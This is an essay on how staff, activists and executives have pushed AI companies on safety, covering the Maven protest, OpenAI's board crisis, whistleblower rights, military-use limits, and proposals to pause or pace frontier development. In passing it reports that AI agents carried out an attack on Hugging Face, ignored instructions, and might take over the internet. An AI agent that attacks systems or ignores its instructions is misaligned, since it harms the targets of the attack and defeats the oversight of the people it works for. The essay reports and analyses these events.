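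The public record shows companies copying one another. OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework and in promising to admit embedded evaluators. It had other reasons to act both times, though, and neither case shows whether recruits had any influence. OpenAI went first on whistleblowing policies and Anthropic followed, so a company can set an example without having been founded by cautious people.

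Recruits probably have more influence over cheap practices than expensive ones. Suppose a company estimates that it loses $5 million for each researcher it fails to hire. A fuller safety report that costs $10 million saves the company money if it attracts more than two researchers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A training delay that costs $800 million would have to attract more than 160.

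Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may say what Anthropic wants to hear. Someone who mainly wants the salary or the best models to work on has a reason to praise Anthropic's safety research in an interview, and may give that same reason to the companies they reject. Those companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about safety. They might adopt the practice, but would have little reason to keep it once they noticed it made no difference to hiring.

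His more serious objection is that Anthropic's example also speeds up AI development. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over the others but also pushes them to go faster. He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it does so only sometimes, and that even its best practices are far from adequate for the systems it is trying to build. If he is right, rivals who copied all of those practices would still be unsafe, and they would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

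Amodei's account allows for a slower strategy. In a footnote he says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind, put less pressure on its rivals to hurry and still attract recruits who care about safety. The choice between the two strategies depends mainly on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind, which Amodei doesn't estimate.

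## Employee letters, resignations and the use of board power

Recruits can turn a company down, but employees know more about what it is doing, and it depends on them to keep doing it. Since 2018, staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have organised letters and resigned in public. They have won more freedom to talk about dangers but have rarely persuaded a company to give up business for long. Their most powerful revolt, a threat by nearly all of OpenAI's staff to leave, reversed a decision by directors who had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of its profits.

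### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously if they think the people complaining might leave. But exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about a problem are often the first to go. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where customers could send their goods by lorry instead of rail, and the railways stayed bad because the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched.

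AI researchers are well placed to put pressure on their employers by resigning and by speaking out. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and a rival will usually hire anyone who does, so a threat to leave is believable and losing the researcher would hurt the company badly. A researcher who leaves may also tell the public what she saw. However, a rival may gain whatever her employer loses, which is a drawback if she wants the whole industry to be more careful.

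### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, which used software to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the AI. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 eventually signed, nearly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen people resigned.

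In June Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse the following year. Within a week it published its AI Principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it would still work with the military in other ways. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the protest contributed to Google's decision.

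Google had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. If each resignation cost the company $1 million in recruitment and lost work, a dozen would have cost more than the contract brought in. But journalists later obtained emails mentioning a budget that might grow to $250 million a year, enough for a company to afford to lose a couple of hundred engineers. That October Google also withdrew from the competition for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won the contract anyway.

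Project Maven continued without Google. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, and the targeting system that grew out of Maven, run by the software company Palantir, later used Anthropic's Claude. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. The company dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Its managers had already become less patient with protest. In April 2024 they dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel.

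### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had far more formal power than any group of petitioners. The company was controlled by a non-profit whose directors had a duty to make AI benefit humanity, even at investors' expense. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had links to effective altruism.

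The directors told the staff almost nothing about their reasons for dismissing Altman. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered him a job, and most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday night the directors agreed to take Altman back. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, was the only one of the four directors to stay on the board.

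Signers risked very little because, according to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt while Altman was out. Once most employees had signed, anyone who held out also faced the prospect of working in an almost empty office.

The affair is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review for the new board, the directors acted within their authority and did so because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had misled the board, including about safety procedures, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct,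 but the staff did not see it before they had to choose a side.

OpenAI later planned to end the non-profit's control. In April 2025 more than 30 people, nine of them former employees, asked California's attorney general to step in (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Less than two weeks later OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, a decision it said it had made after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter may have made little difference, because both attorneys general were already examining the plan and Elon Musk was suing over it. The attorneys general almost certainly influenced the decision, since they could block the plan whatever the staff thought of it.

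### Non-disparagement agreements and a right to warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Those who signed also had to keep the promise secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, had refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

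Altman apologised the next day and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within a week the company had told former employees that they would keep their shares, and had released most of them from the promise. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the change, and hardly anyone was willing to defend the old agreements in public. The company also faced legal pressure. That July, lawyers for a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged people from reporting to it.

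On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published a letter asking for "a right to warn". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. They wanted AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism of the company over risks;
- to provide an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
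- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and that much of what worried them was legal. Platformer criticized them for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged. The signers could have answered that the confidentiality agreements they were protesting limited what they could disclose.

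The first two requests have had some success. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them. OpenAI and later Anthropic published whistleblowing policies. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also give anyone who files an anonymous internal report monthly updates on their response.

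The law gives much less protection to someone who wants to warn the public. It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to act, but not reports to journalists. It also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and sees something alarming may not be protected.

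Requests that would have required more of companies had little success in the same period. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Kokotajlo estimated that by August about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI had left, which is the loss of voice that Hirschman warned about. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked California's governor to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it.

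### Two limits on military AI

The dispute that led to the QuitGPT boycott also tested staff at Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. In early 2026 the department insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

In late February employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses. They accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against one another and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." In Bicchieri's terms, they were trying to create the expectation that others would follow the norm. But the letter could only show what each company's staff thought, and an executive deciding whether to refuse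 a contract needs to know what executives at the other companies will sign.

Axios found more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first day it reported. The total was over 450 when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared, and nearly 900 by Nolan's 10 March article. Even if all 900 had worked at Google, they would have been less than 0.5% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, a tenth of the share that protested against Maven. More than 100 Google AI workers wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*.

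OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. Altman said the contract respected both principles, while Nolan wrote that OpenAI had seemingly accepted the terms Anthropic rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned, saying both questions had deserved more deliberation. Within days OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, but it kept the contract. Staff, customers and journalists had all criticised the deal, so the letter was at most part of the reason for the new wording.

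The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for companies that might let an enemy sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked most of the government's measures. She mentioned that several briefs supporting Anthropic had warned that the punishment would discourage open discussion of AI safety.

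The two courts disagreed. In August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful, writing that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation keeps Claude out of the military's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Also in September, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

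Keeping its two limits cost Anthropic the contract and hundreds of millions of dollars that an investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr. had planned to put into the company, although the publicity also brought Claude many new users. But Anthropic's leaders set these limits themselves, so this is not a case of staff overcoming reluctant managers.

The limits were also much narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that Google's staff had asked for in 2018. In June 2026 Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and that such a use would not have violated its limits. The staff who signed the February letter did not object to other military work either.

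### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who helped train Anthropic's models, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure they were under, without calling it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

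Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. This made it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. He was giving a well-informed opinion about where the race was heading, rather than exposing something Anthropic had done.

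Safety researchers had resigned publicly from both companies in February, but the response this time was much greater. By the next day X had counted more than 115 million views of the post. It helped that colleagues agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In November Axios still described Hubinger as the company's alignment lead. Staff at Anthropic can evidently say alarming things in public and keep their jobs, at least when they also defend their employer's intentions.

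Dozens of members of Congress called for action that week. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from staff and included members who seldom joined debates about AI. But most of their proposals were older. Representative Ted Lieu was already promoting his "kill switch" bill, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had said in July that he had been working on legislation "for quite a while". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found little urgency among congressional leaders. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The House had only four working days left before the November elections.

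New York City's council invited Coxon to testify on 5 October, alongside representatives of AI companies, as it considered its own bills. His resignation quickly drew attention to the issue, but nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic changed a practice because of it, and he had not asked the company for a specific change.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said "a thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved.

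The researchers gave their own account in the letter they posted on 8 October. Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He and his colleagues added in the letter that OpenAI was making up its rules for such investigations as it went along. Balesni, who had been working on the agreement between companies to keep reasoning readable, said he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything with outsiders.

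OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting and, she says, failed to remove it when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. The three also mention rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but they say OpenAI never raised this accusation with them.

The two accounts conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. Korbak and Balesni do not deny giving outsiders information. They say this was within their mandate, while OpenAI says it broke clear rules. The researchers' account is much more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in it, and the company may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets. OpenAI could have acted sincerely and still frightened other staff. Korbak and colleagues argue that if people can be dismissed in October for conduct that was normal in September,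 everyone has to guess what is allowed.

A similar dispute had arisen in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking. He said he had only shared a safety document with outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive, and that an earlier memo he had sent the board about poor security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his concerns were the reason. Both disputes were about contact with outside experts, which safety staff regard as part of their work and a company's security team may regard as a leak. SB 53 would not clearly protect staff who disclose information to METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor a colleague.

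In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to admit outside evaluators, keep reasoning readable, and set out how employees may work with independent safety organisations. OpenAI included METR in its November programme, so it did not end that relationship over the dismissals. But it has not publicly given staff the rules on outside contacts that the three requested.

Later that month, more than two dozen people described the mood inside OpenAI and Anthropic for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Others expected researchers to find a solution. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous and not all of them worked at the two companies, so the article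 can't show how many employees agree.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to delays in training a recent model. Those delays came before the article, so the article did not cause them, but staff may have done so by raising the same worries privately.

### Cheap demands and expensive ones

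The demands that companies granted and then kept to were mostly about the rights of their own staff:

| Demand | Who supported it | What the company did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: end Maven and never build warfare technology (2018) | More than 4,000 signers, nearly 5% of staff | Let the contract lapse and banned work on weapons | Ban dropped in February 2025 |
| OpenAI: reinstate Altman (2023) | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Reinstated him within five days | Altman still in charge |
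| OpenAI: let former staff criticise it (2024) | A few former staff, then the press | Released most of them within a week | Some protection for whistleblowers in California law |
| OpenAI and Google: refuse two military uses (2026) | Nearly 900 signers by March | OpenAI signed a contract, then added wording on surveillance | OpenAI still supplies the military |
| OpenAI: clear rules for contact with outside experts (2026) | Three dismissed researchers | Defended the dismissals | No public rules |

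In November 2018, a few months after the Maven protest, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. A week later Google stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration, and early the next year it extended the change to other disputes. It refused to put an employee representative on its board. Google thus granted employees a right that had little effect on the company, but kept its control over decisions. The arbitration change has lasted longer than Google's pledge on weapons.

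But the walkout was also about five times as large as the Maven protest, and its participants were complaining about their own treatment, which may have made them more determined. The table has only a handful of cases, they differ in many other ways, and all of them reached the newspapers. Voice also works when a manager quietly delays a launch after an argument with her team, but nobody outside will hear of it, so the public record probably understates what staff achieve.

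How much a demand could hurt the company's business seems to matter more than whether it concerns staff rights. Letting staff speak to outside experts takes no revenue away directly, but it could expose secrets or lead to a report that delays a launch. OpenAI has restricted that right much more tightly than the right to complain after leaving. The demand over Maven concerned Google's business, but Google could meet it without losing much revenue while its military business was small. When that business became more attractive, keeping the pledge meant giving up more revenue, and Google dropped it.

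### When directors and staff disagree

Whether a company's leaders can act against the wishes of its workforce depends partly on how many employees object and how easily they can leave. Google's managers overruled protesters in 2024 without much difficulty because the protesters were a small minority and most of their colleagues kept working. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors faced a nearly unanimous workforce, an investor, Microsoft, that was ready to employ all of it, and a share sale that depended on the outcome. Without Microsoft's offer, many of the employees who signed the letter might have been less willing to leave.

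A board trying to stop a dangerous project would have an advantage over the directors who dismissed Altman, because stopping a project doesn't require anyone's cooperation in the way that running a company does. If the staff left in protest, the project would still stop, at least until they rebuilt it elsewhere. If OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft, they might have been back at work within weeks, with a great deal of computing power and no non-profit board above them. The threat that staff will leave therefore limits what even determined directors can achieve at a single company.

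More of the staff might side with the directors today. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July 2026 petition on pacing, and some of the people who spoke to Axios wanted training to stop. But a board could not rely on their support if it acted as the directors did in 2023, when they asked 770 people to accept the loss of a popular chief executive and gave them a one-sentence explanation. If a board tells staff in advance which test results would make it intervene, and shows them the results when it does, they can judge the decision on the evidence before a rival offers them jobs.

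## Campaigns to slow AI development

If directors or staff slow down one company, its rivals can overtake it, so campaigners have asked all the companies to slow down at once. The companies carried on as before in 2023, but by the end of 2026 several of their chief executives were asking for a slowdown themselves, and Anthropic had postponed a training run by at least six weeks. Faster progress in AI and the attack on Hugging Face explain most of this change, and there is little sign that street protests contributed.

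### The pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

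No company is known to have paused. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so OpenAI could have complied for a while without changing its plans. In May, Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for development to stop.

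The biologists who halted their own experiments in 1974 specified which experiments they were stopping. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 gave no way to measure that power, and few of its signers could have trained such a model. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about research, but companies could also have used the six months to improve their security or agree on rules, neither of which required a stronger model.

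### Small crowds

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI work, and it forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London because, he told Transformer, a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company. DeepMind is not known to have changed anything in response.

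PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition is easier than marching, but the town has far fewer people than London.

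A trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about harms from AI and measured how willing each harm made them to act. On an index that set the most motivating harm, environmental damage, at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

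Campaigners could attract more people by talking about data centres, but someone who joins to protect the local water supply may be satisfied when the company builds elsewhere. Warnings about extinction can also persuade a different audience. ControlAI, another campaign group, used them to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond calling for a six-month pause. It published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signers included Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but no head of a frontier AI company.

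### Whether extremists help moderates

Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A legislator may think it drastic to make companies wait 60 days before using a new model if that is the only proposal, but may see it as a compromise if the radical flank is demanding that the companies close. Those demands may also lead the legislator to decide that everyone who worries about AI is a fanatic.

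Most of the evidence comes from other movements. In experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in 2022 that support for a moderate group rose when another group with the same cause used radical tactics. Radical demands alone had no such effect. Social Change Lab surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The lab also credits Insulate Britain, another group that blocked roads, with making home insulation a prominent issue, although the group said it had failed.

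Nobody has published a comparable survey about AI. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Anton Leicht, who wants the safety community to stay small, had warned that a popular campaign would link serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

### From pausing to pacing

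On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published Pacing the Frontier, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools were meant to make it possible to slow down later. The petition did not ask any company to slow down yet, and it avoided the word "pause". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

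The petition's signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and later numbered more than 1,300, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition was not simply staff pressuring their managers.

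Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the word "pacing" helped because people could sign the petition without believing the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the petition existed but complained that it was "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who thought a bridge had even a small chance of collapsing with everyone on it would close it, and would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

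The word "pacing" fits both versions of the radical flank idea. PauseAI and the 2023 letter may have made pacing seem moderate, or they may have made "pause" so unpopular that the organisers had to find another word.

### Amodei changes his mind

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. On 12 September he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable.

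His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a more capable group of agents, behaving as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

After embedded evaluators, his next step was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping to overcome legal obstacles. The last step was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify one. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

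Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also disagreed, although his chief scientist had signed the July petition. He argued that people won't use agents that ignore their instructions, so companies already have a reason to make them safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to wait (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on, said a company should pause if it finds a product unsafe and otherwise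 "run as fast as they can".

Muse shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product on its own. But customers mainly protect themselves. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never for sale, so customers could not have punished OpenAI by refusing to buy it. Zuckerberg also mentioned legal liability, which covers harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

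### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, would wait longer if necessary, and was not responding to any incident. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes both steps. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

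He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress and is probably slightly too low.

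The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. If the new model would make its researchers 6% faster and they got it 42 days late, they would lose 2.5 days of work, provided they trained the later, more dangerous models on schedule.

Amodei and the forecasters can both be right. A company that launches its best product six weeks late may lose a lot of customers even if its research hardly slows. The forecast also leaves out better security, which Amodei gave as the main purpose of the delay and which could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

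The waiting rule could do more because it would apply to one model after another. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Wait before using each new model in research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
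|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Researchers would spend each wait using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse, so even the 60-day rule falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The estimates assume that companies follow the rule throughout, but Anthropic has adopted its 14-day version only as an experiment. They also depend on guesses about how much AI speeds up research, so the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

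### OpenAI's proposed limits

At the end of November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits that none would cross until people were better able to understand and monitor AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct word a probability of one half the first time and one eighth the second, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been guessing between four equally likely words each time. Better predictions mean lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

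Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, and it is relevant to monitoring because OpenAI had found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text. But Pachocki acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game it, for example by training a model without the letter Z, which might be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They think a perplexity limit would be useful but prefer other measures, and Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

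OpenAI has said it wants shared limits, but it has not said it will stop at a limit if its rivals do not. Anthropic has gone further by postponing a training run.

### The prisoner's dilemma

With only two companies, the payoffs used earlier for careful and hasty companies look like this (company A's payoff comes first):

| | B slows down | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
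| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gains 1 by rushing whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

Two rival companies can both slow down if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows down for as long as the other does, and after each round there is a probability q that the race continues. A company that cheats gains 1 in each round until its rival notices and starts rushing too, then loses 2 in every later round. If the rival notices after one round, cheating brings no expected gain as long as q is at least 1/3. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, q⁴ must be at least 1/3, so q must be at least about 76%.

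Amodei wants evaluators inside every company before the companies agree on a pace, because detecting violations quickly lets them cooperate even when the future is fairly uncertain. But a company that expects to win the race for good in the next round has little to fear from retaliation, so an agreement becomes harder to keep as companies get closer to winning.

The numbers also leave out the danger that the campaigners worry about. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, the payoff when both rush should be far below zero. A would then choose to slow down if doing so prevented the catastrophe. But if B could cause the catastrophe alone, A would suffer just as much after slowing down.

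### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, making the subscriptions less valuable. They pointed mainly to the executives' public statements of 12 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani 2026) reports that they also traced the alleged plan to the July petition. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyer said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety.

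American courts are usually hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. The subscribers still have to prove that an agreement existed. So far the public evidence shows only that several executives favoured the same idea on the same day.

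Antitrust law thus allows a company to slow down alone, which the prisoner's dilemma makes unattractive, but may forbid companies from agreeing to slow down together, which would solve the dilemma. Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. On 3 September the sponsors of AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois had also called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). But state legislators can't grant an exemption from federal antitrust law.

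### The fear of China

Even if every American company slowed down, Chinese companies might not. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, so a six-week halt to all progress would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead. He opposes a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies have a large advantage in computing power and should not squander it.

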